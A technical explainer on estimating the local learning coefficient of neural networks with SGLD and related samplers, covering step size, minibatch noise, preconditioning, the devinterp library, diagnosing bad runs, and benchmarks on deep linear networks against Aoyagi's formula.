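Smaller steps make the chain converge more slowly. After t steps from w*, the variance has reached a fraction of about 1 − exp(−εat) of its final value. For deep linear networks with about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps, γ = 1 and a million examples, so nβ was about 72,000. After such a run, a direction with curvature 0.014 has reached 64 percent of its final contribution to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.001 only 7 percent. The pull toward w* alone would have reduced both contributions only slightly.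 At these settings, run length therefore sets a much higher cut-off on curvature than γ does. The effect on the estimate depends on how many directions have curvature this low.

The same calculation helps explain why the samples stay local. Along a completely flat direction, 50,000 steps of this size produce a variance of only 0.001. With a million such directions, the chain ends about 32 units from w*, while exact samples are typically 1,000 units away.

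### Noise from minibatches

The error in a minibatch gradient acts as extra noise. If the gradients of single examples have variance c along some direction, a minibatch of m examples adds ε²(nβ)²c/(4m) to the intended variance ε of each step. The ratio of the added variance to the intended variance is ε(nβ)²c/(4m), which is proportional to the step size. It would go to zero under a schedule of shrinking steps, but it doesn't with fixed steps. The ratio is about 0.05c for the deep linear networks above, with minibatches of 500.

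The value of c depends on the task. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of the loss on each example is zero at w*, and c is small nearby. This favourable case applies to Lau and colleagues' experiments on deep linear networks, because they generated the outputs without noise. A language model cannot predict every next word with certainty, so its gradients vary between examples even at the best weights.

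Recording the minibatch loss takes no extra computation, because the sampler already computes this loss to get the gradient. If the minibatch is independent of the current weights, its loss is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w_t). Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and go through it in fixed batches. From the second pass on, the weights depend a little on each batch, so the estimate is only approximately unbiased.

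These errors mostly average out over a long run, but an error in the loss at w* does not, and the estimator multiplies it by nβ. An error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 72 when nβ = 72,000 and by 0.03 when nβ = 30. The pseudocode avoids this error by computing the baseline, the loss at w*, on the whole dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead subtract the loss on the first minibatch. The sampler described in Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package* by default averages the baseline over as many batches as there are chains.

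### Samplers that reject steps

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes the step-size bias by checking each step before taking it. From the current weights w, it proposes new weights w′ with a full-gradient Langevin step and computes

r = π(w′) q(w | w′) / (π(w) q(w′ | w)).

Here q(w′ | w) is the density of proposing w′ from w, a Gaussian with mean w + (ε/2)∇log π(w) and variance ε. MALA accepts the proposal with probability min(1, r). Otherwise the chain stays at w, and w is counted as a sample again. The unknown normalising constant of π cancels in r. Under this rule, a chain distributed as π moves from w to w′ as often as from w′ to w, for every pair of points, so the long-run distribution is exactly π at any step size for which the chain still moves.

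Each proposal needs the loss and gradient on the full dataset. Minibatches are a poor substitute because r contains the change in loss multiplied by nβ inside an exponential, which magnifies any error in that change. Lau and colleagues say that an acceptance check for minibatch samplers is typically ineffective or inefficient, and they compute the acceptance probability only as a diagnostic. In their comparison on a small ReLU network, MALA and SGLD gave similar estimates.

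Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes longer moves than Langevin dynamics. It treats −log π as potential energy, gives the weights a random momentum, follows their frictionless motion over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Each sample therefore takes many gradients over the full dataset, but it can lie far from the previous one, whereas a Langevin chain moves in a random walk. The No-U-Turn Sampler is a form of HMC that automatically stops each path when it starts to turn back. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses this sampler to estimate the LLC of networks trained to satisfy differential equations.

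HMC can also serve as a reference for samplers that need less computation. *lambda_hat*, a collection of benchmark code by the GitHub user danmackinlay, runs HMC and SGLD on the same networks, with up to about 100,000 weights, and treats the HMC result as the "true" LLC. This allows SGLD to be tested on nonlinear networks, for which exact values are mostly unknown. According to the repository's description, HMC is expected to become unworkable as the number of weights or examples grows. The comparison can reveal errors in SGLD, but not errors that come from the estimator both methods use.

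Two other samplers combine momentum with minibatches and have no accept-or-reject step. Stochastic gradient HMC uses friction to remove the energy that gradient noise adds to the motion. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat raises the friction when the weights move too fast and lowers it when they move too slowly.

### Preconditioning

SGLD uses one step size for every weight, which is inefficient when curvature differs greatly between directions. If the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and there is no localizing pull, the steep direction diverges unless εnβ is below 0.004. At that limit, the shallow direction needs 2,500 steps to reach 63 percent of its final variance. A step size ten times smaller would keep the bias in the steep direction low, but the shallow direction would then need 25,000 steps.

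Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size ε_i. The sampler multiplies the gradient and the pull by ε_i/2 and the noise by √ε_i. In the limit of small steps, any fixed choice of the ε_i changes how fast the chain explores each direction but not the target distribution.

Lau and colleagues used a fixed preconditioner to test whether LLC estimates are unchanged by the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Rescaling two adjacent layers does not affect the true LLC, but it makes the loss much steeper in some directions and much shallower in others, so plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps. They set the step sizes by hand to compensate, and the estimates stayed constant, up to statistical error, as the rescaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. The formula printed in the paper scales the gradient but not the noise, which would give the wrong distribution if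 implemented as written.

In a trained network nobody knows the right step sizes in advance, so adaptive versions infer them from past gradients. RMSPropSGLD, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2016, borrows its rule from the RMSProp optimiser. At each step it updates a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and sets the step size from it:

v_i ← b v_i + (1 − b) g_i²,  ε_i = ε / (√v_i + δ),

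where b is a constant slightly below 1, and δ > 0 prevents division by zero. AdamSGLD does the same and also replaces the gradient g_i with a running average. The average is less noisy, but it includes gradients from weights that the chain has already left. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's versions, the running averages use only the gradient of the loss and exclude the pull. Their benchmark favoured RMSPropSGLD among five samplers.

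This rule only partly compensates for differences in curvature. Once a direction with curvature h has equilibrated, its displacement is typically 1/√(nβh), so its gradient is typically √(h/(nβ)). The step size ε_i is therefore proportional to 1/√h, and the chain equilibrates at a speed proportional to ε_i h, which still grows as √h. In the example above, the two speeds differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Even this gain requires the steep and shallow directions to line up with individual weights, because if both are mixtures of the same weights, separate step sizes can't adjust for them separately.

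Adaptive steps also introduce an error. When step sizes depend on the weights, a Langevin diffusion needs an additional drift term to keep π as its stationary distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode omits this term, which should matter little if the running averages settle and hardly change for the rest of the run.

### Where convergence proofs fail

Proofs that SGLD or the unadjusted Langevin algorithm samples the target distribution π usually assume that the gradient of log π grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. In a network with M layers, each output is a sum of products of M weights, one from each layer. The squared error is therefore a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights, and its gradient has degree 2M − 1. They show that, with probability one, the highest-degree terms do not cancel if the inputs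 have a continuous distribution. Only a single-layer network, whose loss is a quadratic bowl, meets the assumption.

Faster growth can make the algorithm itself diverge. With no pull or noise, a Langevin step on the one-weight loss w⁴ changes w to w(1 − 2εnβw²). If |w| is above 1/√(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this threshold is about 1.2. A chain at 1.5 moves to −3.4, then 53, then about −213,000. A linear pull towards w* is too weak to stop this, because the overshoot grows as the cube of the distance. According to a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues, cited by Hitchcock and Hoogland, the unadjusted algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

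In practice, a chain started at the minimum can give useful averages for a long time before this happens. In the example, typical samples lie within about 0.06 of zero, and the density at the threshold is lower than at the minimum by a factor of around e^138,000, so no feasible run would reach the threshold. This argument is much weaker for a network with millions of weights and a poorly chosen step size, and some of Lau and colleagues' chains did diverge.

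Restricting the weights to a region where the gradient is bounded might restore the proofs, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this would not explain the successful experiments, which used a Gaussian pull and no boundary. They regard why local sampling works as an open theoretical problem. For now, the evidence that SGLD works near degenerate minima comes from models whose true LLC is known.

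### What a run costs

Running SGLD for T steps costs about as much as T training steps with the same batch size, and several chains multiply that cost. The adaptive versions need additional memory, with one extra number per weight for RMSPropSGLD and two for AdamSGLD. Published figures for whole experiments often include training:

| Networks | Sampling per estimate | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
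| Deep linear, about 1,000 to 100 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 10,000 to 50,000 steps | Under 15 A100 minutes per run, some with training |
| Deep linear, about 100,000 to 100 million weights (Hitchcock and Hoogland) | 50,000 steps | 0.5 to 4 H100 minutes per run |
| ReLU digit classifier, 1.9 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 4 chains of 400 steps | Under 10 A100 minutes, with training |
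| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 20 chains of 200 steps | About 30 A100 minutes, with training |
| ResNet18 image classifier (Lau and colleagues) | 2,000 to 3,000 steps | 287 GPU hours for 208 runs, with training and many estimates per run |

In Hitchcock and Hoogland's figures, sampling takes only about eight times as long when the number of weights grows a thousandfold, presumably because the small networks leave much of the GPU idle. For larger networks, sampling time should grow more nearly in proportion to size.

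A single estimate usually takes less compute than training, but tracking the LLC throughout training may take more. In one set of ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues trained each network for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. They made an estimate every 1,000 steps, using 3,000 sampling steps on batches of 2,048, so the estimates processed about 12 times as many images as training did. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that training a four-layer transformer took about an hour on a TPUv4, a Google accelerator, and that a curve of estimates for one attention head took about 15 minutes. At that rate, curves for all 32 heads would take about eight hours.

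### The devinterp library

Much of this work uses devinterp, a Python library from Timaeus. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) described version 1.2.0 in *DevInterp* and warned that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science". By default, that version's sampling function ran 10 chains of 100 draws with no burn-in.

Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the *DevInterp* library around language models in version 2.0. The standard interface takes a model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and a dataset of sequences of equal length. Users can supply their own loss function or use a lower-level routine for more unusual set-ups. The sampler saves the loss on every token to disk, so one run can be used for several analyses. Users can also restrict sampling to chosen weights, such as those of one attention head.

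The same samples can be used to estimate quantities other than the LLC. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses local SGLD sampling to compute susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a language model respond to a small change in the data distribution. Version 2.0 also offers susceptibilities.

The example call for the LLC uses four chains of 200 draws, a step size of 0.001 and nβ = 30. Because nβ is set directly, the temperature no longer depends on the size of the dataset. If each draw is one step of plain SGLD, and we ignore the pull toward the starting point, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.17 to reach 63 percent of its final variance within 200 steps. The estimate therefore mostly reflects directions in which the loss curves fairly sharply.

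The library also includes a script that computes the LLC and susceptibilities of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. The documentation gives no running time, so the figures here are rough estimates. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 800 steps process 26 million tokens and need about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 13 minutes. The same run on a model with 70 billion weights would take about 30 GPU hours, spread over enough GPUs to hold the model and its gradients.

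## Choosing the settings and recognising a bad run

A sampling run usually returns a number even when its settings are badly wrong. The developers of devinterp called LLC estimation more of an art than a science. In *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang (2024) warned that making it reliable takes "some time and pain" and recommended a calibration notebook for picking settings. In the documentation for version 2.0 of *DevInterp*, the developers write that all sampling is sensitive to its settings and link to a Sampling Hyperparameter Guide. The same caution applies to other quantities that depend on local samples, such as the influence functions of Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), which estimate how training examples affect a model.

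Most wrong settings push the estimate in a predictable direction:

| Setting | Effect if too small | Effect if too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Estimate too low | Estimate too high, or the chain diverges |
| Chain length | Estimate too low | Wasted time, and more chances to leave the basin |
| Burn-in | Estimate too low | Fewer samples, so a noisier estimate |
| Localization strength γ | Chain may leave the basin, often giving a low or negative estimate | Estimate too low, because the pull outweighs the loss |
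| nβ | Coarser scale, usually a lower estimate | Smaller steps needed, and errors in the baseline count for more |
| Batch size | Estimate too high, from gradient noise | Slower steps |
| Number of chains | Noisier estimate | Wasted time |

The entries for step size, chain length and large γ follow Lau and colleagues' recommendations, which are based largely on their experience with deep linear networks. The other entries follow from the form of the estimator and the sampler. Calculations below without a named source are direct arithmetic, not published results.

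### Step size and the acceptance rate

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting, since small steps can keep the chain from reaching equilibrium and large ones can bias the estimate upwards or make the chain diverge. Larger networks tend to need smaller steps. For deep linear networks, they lowered ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at about 1,000 weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at about 100 million, and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000 to compensate.

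To check the step size, the paper computes the probability that MALA would accept each SGLD step, without rejecting any. Computing it on one step in twenty is enough. The target is an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large and ε should be decreased. If the average is higher, increasing ε saves computing time. The paper's appendix reverses these two adjustments. Its formula for MALA's proposals also uses a different step-size convention from its SGLD update, so anyone who copies the formula should replace ε with ε/2.

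The target is stricter for large networks. For N quadratic directions with the same curvature h, write a = nβh + γ. The average acceptance rate at equilibrium is then about

2Φ(−s/2), with s = ¼ √N (εa)^(3/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ten directions, an acceptance rate of 0.90 still allows a step-size bias of about 13 percent. With 10,000 directions, the bias at the same rate is only about 1 percent.

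A high acceptance rate does not show that the chain has run long enough. As ε goes to zero, the rate approaches 1, but the chain barely leaves w* and the estimate approaches zero.

The same step size ε may also not suit every network of similar size. When Lau and colleagues used one ε for all deep linear networks in a size class, some runs had low acceptance rates and a few chains diverged. They attribute these differences between runs to local geometry, which varies between networks and between regions of the same network's parameter space.

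### Chain length and burn-in

Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the run until the recorded loss stops rising, and averaging only the losses after that. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. This is because, after t steps from w*, a quadratic direction has reached only a fraction 1 − exp(−εt(nβh + γ)) of its equilibrium contribution.

In the main experiments on ResNet18, with learning rate or momentum varied, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and 3,000 steps. The training set has 50,000 images, so nβ is about 4,600 at β = 1/log n. The formula then gives:

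| Curvature h | Contribution at equilibrium | After 3,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.121 | 0.468 |
| 0.01 | 0.489 | 0.014 | 0.121 |
| 0.001 | 0.411 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

Directions with curvature much below about 0.4 have not equilibrated after 3,000 steps. The pull alone would put the cut-off far lower, at around 0.0002, so chain length limits these estimates.

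The missing contributions are easy to overlook in a loss trace. If a network had 100,000 directions with curvature 0.01, they would add about 1,370 of their eventual 48,900 to the estimate by step 3,000. But they would raise the loss by only about 0.03 over the last 300 steps, which minibatch noise could hide. A trace that looks flat over a short window therefore shows only that the steeper directions have settled.

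Discarding early samples as burn-in removes some of the error. If a direction has reached 63 percent of its equilibrium value by the end of the run, averaging over the whole run gives 37 percent of that value, while averaging over the last tenth, as Lau and colleagues did, gives 61 percent. Recovering the rest requires more steps or larger ones.

Lau and colleagues say that extra steps do not reduce accuracy, but this holds only while the chain stays in the basin. If a chain escapes to lower loss, one remedy they suggest is using shorter chains.

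### The pull and the temperature

As γ grows, directions with curvature h below γ/(nβ) drop out of the estimate. If γ far exceeds nβh in every direction, the contributions add up to about nβ tr(H)/(2γ), where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The estimate then measures total curvature instead of counting directions. A chain that is far too short has the same problem, with εt in place of 1/γ.

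When chains diverge or fall to lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. But they used γ = 100 in two of their experiments. For the digit classifier, this puts the cut-off at a curvature of about 0.02, close to the limit that the 400-step chains impose anyway. For the small language model, they set β = 1/log 100. If n is also 100, nβ is about 22 and the cut-off is about 4.6, so the pull would hide all but the steepest directions. The estimates were very similar across ten training runs, but they could be similar even if the pull hid most of the geometry.

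The cut-off can also make a regular model look singular. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, with inputs between −1 and 1 or in a narrower interval. The estimates were below half the degree. The model is regular, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients may give the same function on a limited interval, which would make the model singular.

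The settings are a better explanation. Lakkapragada used γ = 1, ε = 0.001 and 2,000 steps, which is long enough for even the flattest directions to reach 86 percent of their equilibrium contribution. At β = 1/log n, nβ is about 80 and the cut-off is about 0.012. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree 10 already has a direction with curvature below one millionth. Such a direction adds 1/2 to the true LLC but almost nothing to the estimate. Narrower intervals flatten the loss further, which is consistent with Lakkapragada's lower estimates for those intervals. At degree 500 and above, the training loss is also completely flat in some directions, because there are only 500 data points.

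Lowering nβ usually lowers the estimate but can raise it. For example, the loss w⁴/(w² + 0.01) behaves like a fourth power close to zero and like a quadratic further out. Its true LLC is 1/4, but without a pull towards the starting point, the estimate rises towards 1/2 as nβ falls. A larger nβ brings the estimate closer to the theoretical limit, but the step size must shrink in proportion to keep the chain stable.

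Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same γ and nβ. In practice they also need the same step size and chain length, because few runs equilibrate in every direction. For each set of ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues chose the settings in one calibration run and then used them for every network and checkpoint.

### Batch size and number of chains

Gradient noise from small minibatches spreads the samples too widely and raises the estimate. If doubling the batch size lowers the estimate noticeably, the batches were too small for that step size. Larger batches or smaller steps will help.

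In Lau and colleagues' comparison, SGLD and MALA gave similar estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, even when SGLD used batches of only 32. But the labels contained no noise, so we can infer little about language models from this agreement.

Averaging several independent chains divides the random error by the square root of their number but does not remove any bias they share. If the chains disagree, at least some of them are unreliable. One diverged chain can dominate the average, so looking at each chain separately helps. Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* returns the estimate and the loss trace of every chain.

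### Looking for a plateau

A sweep over settings can reveal errors that a single run does not. The documentation for Timaeus' *devinterp package* describes a tool that runs the estimator at every combination of several step sizes and inverse temperatures. By default, it uses eight values of each, with step sizes from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01, and plots the average over the last 50 steps. The user looks for a plateau, a range of settings over which the estimate hardly changes. On a plateau in step size, the steps are large enough for the chain to equilibrate and small enough to avoid the upward bias.

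Some networks may have no plateau. Suppose there are N directions in every tenfold range of curvature. With a fixed number of steps and a weak pull, raising ε tenfold lets about N more directions equilibrate and adds about N/2 to the estimate. The estimate therefore keeps growing with ε until the chain becomes unstable, so it can be interpreted only alongside its settings.

A plateau can also be misleading. With γ = 100 and ε = 0.001, as in the small language model, every direction equilibrates within a few tens of steps. The estimate would then hardly depend on chain length, even if the pull towards the starting point masked most of the loss's effect on the sampler. Varying γ as well would reveal this masking.

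### Negative estimates

The true LLC is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the average sampled loss is below the loss at w*. This can happen because w* is not a minimum, or because the chain has left the basin of w* for a region of lower loss. An inaccurate estimate of the loss at w* can also make the LLC estimate negative, particularly when nβ is large.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) includes plots of healthy chains and of a chain that escapes. The network has 18 weights and compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions before reconstructing them. In the healthy chains, the loss fluctuates above its starting value. The escaping chain falls to a different critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) with lower loss and stays there.

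They report a loss of 0.0687 at one critical point, a pentagon, and 0.0482 at another, the hexagon, whose LLC is 8.5. They used 5,000 examples, so nβ is about 587 at β = 1/log n. If a chain starts at the pentagon but spends the run around the hexagon, the difference in loss lowers the estimate by about 12, from the hexagon's 8.5 to about −3.6.

Smaller steps make escapes less likely but require longer runs. Chen and colleagues set the step size by hand for groups of critical points with similar loss, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point and discarded any chain with more than 5 percent of its samples below the starting loss. This rule removes escaped chains, but it can also bias the average upwards because it rejects chains only for low losses.

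Hand-picked step sizes make the estimates harder to compare. With the smallest step size, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.3 to reach 63 percent of equilibrium, but with the largest, 0.003 is enough. The estimates also rise with step size, from between 0 and 1 at the smallest to between 7.7 and 9.9 at the largest. Chen and colleagues report that the order of the estimates matches theory, but the step sizes alone would push the estimates in the same direction.

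Setting the step size by hand is also impractical when tracking a network through training, because nobody knows in advance which critical points it will pass. Chen and colleagues used one setting for their training curves and obtained some negative estimates. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverged chains from their ResNet18 results by hand. They say these cases were too rare to change the curves, but that having fewer repeats widened the error bars.

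### Checkpoints that are not minima

Researchers often estimate the LLC at checkpoints saved during training, when the loss is still falling. These checkpoints are generally not minima, so they have no true LLC for the estimate to approach.

The algorithm still returns a number, which combines two effects. Noise raises the loss in steep directions, while the gradient steps continue training, which lowers it. If the chain settles around a point whose loss is Δ below the checkpoint's, the estimate is nβΔ lower than it would be with that point's loss as the baseline. A drop of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46 in the ResNet18 experiments, but by only 0.3 at nβ = 30.

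Sampling can train the network considerably further. Apart from the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint, each sampling step for ResNet18 is a training step with a learning rate of about 0.0005. Over 3,000 steps, the chain moves about as far downhill as it would in 140 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The rise in loss along steep directions can outweigh this descent, so the estimate can be positive even if the checkpoint is not a minimum. Running the same updates without noise would show how much the loss falls.

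Late in training, the problem may be negligible. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the descent can lower the estimate by at most nβL_n(w*). For the ResNet18, this bound is less than 5 at a training loss of 0.001, but about 4,600 at a loss of 1. A change in the estimate between two early checkpoints may therefore reflect a change in slope rather than degeneracy.

Even a fully trained network may not be at a minimum of the loss that the sampler uses. In some ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues trained with a penalty α‖w‖² on the weights but left it out when sampling. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the unpenalised loss is −2αw, so the chain can lower the unpenalised loss by moving towards larger weights. They found lower estimates under stronger penalties, and some of that decrease may come from this drop in loss during sampling.

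## Tests against known values

Researchers can check an LLC estimate only when they know the true value, which they don't for nearly all neural networks. Deep linear networks are the main exception. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, W_M⋯W₂W₁x, so it can represent only what a single matrix can. But its loss has degenerate minima if it has two or more matrices. A formula gives the true coefficient for any depth and width, which makes tests possible on networks with 100 million weights. Before those tests, Furman and Lau point out, the SGLD estimator had recovered true values only in toy models with two weights.

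### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the global learning coefficient of deep linear networks. As Lau and colleagues restate it, the formula depends only on the layer widths H₀, …, H_M, from input to output, and the rank r of the true map, the matrix product that generated the data.

Subtracting the rank from each width gives Δ_j = H_j − r. The formula uses the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest Δ. Two conditions on their sum S fix ℓ: S must be at least ℓ times the largest Δ among these layers, and less than ℓ times the smallest Δ among the others. Layers with equal Δ are all in or all out. With a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, the coefficient is

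λ = ½(r(H₀ + H_M) − r²) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ Δ_iΔ_j.

The last sum runs over all pairs of selected layers. The first term is half the number of degrees of freedom of an H_M × H₀ matrix of rank r, and the other terms depend on how far the layer widths exceed r.

For two 2×2 matrices and a true map of zero, every width is 2 and r = 0, so every Δ is 2. All three layers count, which gives ℓ = 2, S = 6 and a = 2. The first two terms vanish, so λ = −36/8 + 12/2 = 3/2. A regular model with eight weights would have a coefficient of 4. If the true map has rank 1 or 2 instead, the formula gives λ = 2. This example and the other calculations in this section are direct arithmetic unless a source is named.

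Adding layers tends to lower the coefficient. For 100×100 matrices and a true map of zero, the coefficient is 5,000 with one matrix, 3,750 with two and 2,525 with a hundred, even though the number of weights rises from 10,000 to a million. Lau and colleagues found the same trend in random networks with 2 to 800 layers.

### Minima with equal loss but different coefficients

The formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima, whereas sampling estimates the LLC at the particular minimum where it starts. The two can differ, as in the 2×2 example, where any pair of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0 fits the data perfectly but the LLC depends on their ranks.

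Suppose W₂ is invertible and W₁ is zero. The product stays zero only if all four entries of W₁ stay zero, while the entries of W₂ can vary freely. The loss is quadratic in four directions and flat in the other four, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2.

Suppose both matrices have rank 1. A rank-1 matrix W₂ has three degrees of freedom. Each column of W₁ must be a multiple of the one direction that W₂ sends to zero, so W₁ adds two more. The minima form a smooth five-dimensional surface in the eight-dimensional weight space. The loss rises quadratically in the remaining three directions, so the LLC is 3/2, the global value.

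The gap can be larger in deep networks. If a network has a hundred 100×100 matrices, of which 99 are invertible and one is zero, the LLC at those weights is 5,000, almost twice the 2,525 from the formula.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they compare a local estimate with a global value. They don't expect LLCs to differ much among the global minima of a deep linear network, but say they aren't certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the formula as though it gave the LLC at the true weights.

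The difference affects both tests because they generate true weights by reducing the rank of each matrix with probability one half. With two square matrices of width h, exactly one has reduced rank in half of all cases. The LLC is then h²/2 whatever the reduced rank r, but the formula gives a value lower by a fraction of about (1 − r/h)²/4. This fraction is 25 percent at rank zero and averages about 8 percent over random ranks. A perfect estimator would therefore seem to overestimate in such a test. Chains that are too short give low estimates, so the two errors can partly cancel.

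### Linear networks with up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues drew random architectures in six size classes:

| Approximate weights | Layers | Layer widths | Examples n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
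| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

For each network they drew random true weights, reduced the ranks as described above, and computed noise-free outputs for inputs with entries between −10 and 10. They then ran SGLD from the true weights. In a second version of the test, they trained the network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and ran SGLD from the trained weights.

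According to the paper, the matrix entries were standard normal. This is very unlikely to be right for the deeper networks, because twenty layers of width 500 would enlarge an input by a factor of about 10²⁷. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who say they generate problems in the same way, scale the entries down according to layer width.

The estimates follow the theoretical values closely in every size class. Starting from trained weights instead of the true weights made no visible difference, which matters because researchers never know the true weights in practice. The paper plots the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ for each class but gives no averages.

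The comparison leaves out some chains that diverged. The paper reports about 600 runs including failures, and the table includes 545, but the paper does not give the number of failures at each size. The number of runs also depended on the available computing time, so the low count for the largest networks does not necessarily mean that more of their runs failed.

Lau and colleagues retuned the step size and run length for each class. Their tuning advice comes largely from these networks, so the test does not show how well that advice works on an unfamiliar architecture. The wide range of inputs also helps the sampler by increasing the curvature of the loss. If the loss is the squared error summed over outputs, every direction in a single-layer network has a curvature of about 67. In the longest runs, a curvature of only about 0.014 is enough for a direction to come most of the way to equilibrium.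 Deeper networks also have shallower directions, and a language model may not have a comparable margin.

### SGLD against a sampler with full gradients

Lau and colleagues tested whether minibatches distort the estimate, which can be done without knowing the exact value. They compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step and corrects for step-size errors. The test network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty ReLU units each and ten outputs, or about 800 weights. They chose its true weights at random and used the network with those weights to label the data, without noise. Both samplers started at the true weights with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used minibatches of 32.

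For datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two methods "agree almost exactly", as Furman and Lau put it in their earlier report of the experiment. SGLD needed far less computation, especially on the larger datasets.

The agreement rules out a large error from minibatches in this network. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are close to the true LLC, because both methods use the same estimator and step size. At n = 100, a direction with curvature 1 needs about 4,400 steps to reach 63 percent of its final variance, compared with about 12 steps at n = 100,000. If the runs were too short for some directions, both estimates would be too low by about the same amount.

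### A benchmark of five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the linear-network test into a benchmark for samplers. They compared plain SGLD, the adaptive versions RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, and two samplers that use momentum, stochastic gradient HMC and the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat. The networks came from four classes with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, and each batch of experiments covered 100 networks. Every run started at the true weights and took 50,000 steps, of which only the last tenth counted toward the estimate. They tried a range of step sizes and recorded the relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, its spread across networks and the share of runs that broke down numerically. The benchmark took about 1,000 GPU hours.

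Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but this alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Small steps lead to underestimates and large ones to overestimates, so the average error has to cross zero somewhere unless the chains diverge first. In practice, the true value is unknown, so nobody can pick the step size where the crossing occurs. The width of the range of step sizes that give good estimates matters more, and it differed between samplers.

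RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other three. They also balanced low average error and low spread better. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. Like the paper by Lau and colleagues, the paper gives the errors as plots instead of a table.

The adaptive samplers' advantage was clearest for the networks with 1 million and 10 million weights. The results were less clear at 100,000 weights, which Hitchcock and Hoogland take as a hint that the best sampler may depend on network size.

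Another possible explanation is noise in the baseline, which is the loss at the true weights. The benchmark adds noise of variance 1/4 to each output and computes the baseline from a single minibatch of 500 examples. With 275 outputs, a typical number for the smallest class of networks, the baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Multiplying by nβ, which is about 72,000, gives an error of about 19,000 in the estimate. The true coefficient of a network with 275 inputs and 275 outputs is at most about 38,000. In the largest class, with 1,750 inputs and outputs, the error is about 48,000 and the maximum coefficient is 1.5 million. If the code follows the paper's description, the small networks are therefore a much noisier test with any sampler.

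Many applications need only the order of several LLCs, for example to tell whether the coefficient rose or fell during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured the order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs of networks whose estimates have the same order as the true values. For the larger models, the adaptive samplers again scored well over a wider range of step sizes. They ordered the networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This is plausible because an estimator that always returned 40 percent of the true value would still preserve the order perfectly.

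But the benchmark makes it fairly easy to order networks by their coefficients. Layer widths in the largest class range from 500 to 3,000, and the coefficient scales roughly with the square of the width, so the true values of two random networks often differ by a large factor. Two checkpoints from the same training run may differ by only a few percent, and an estimator that scores well on the benchmark may still order them incorrectly.

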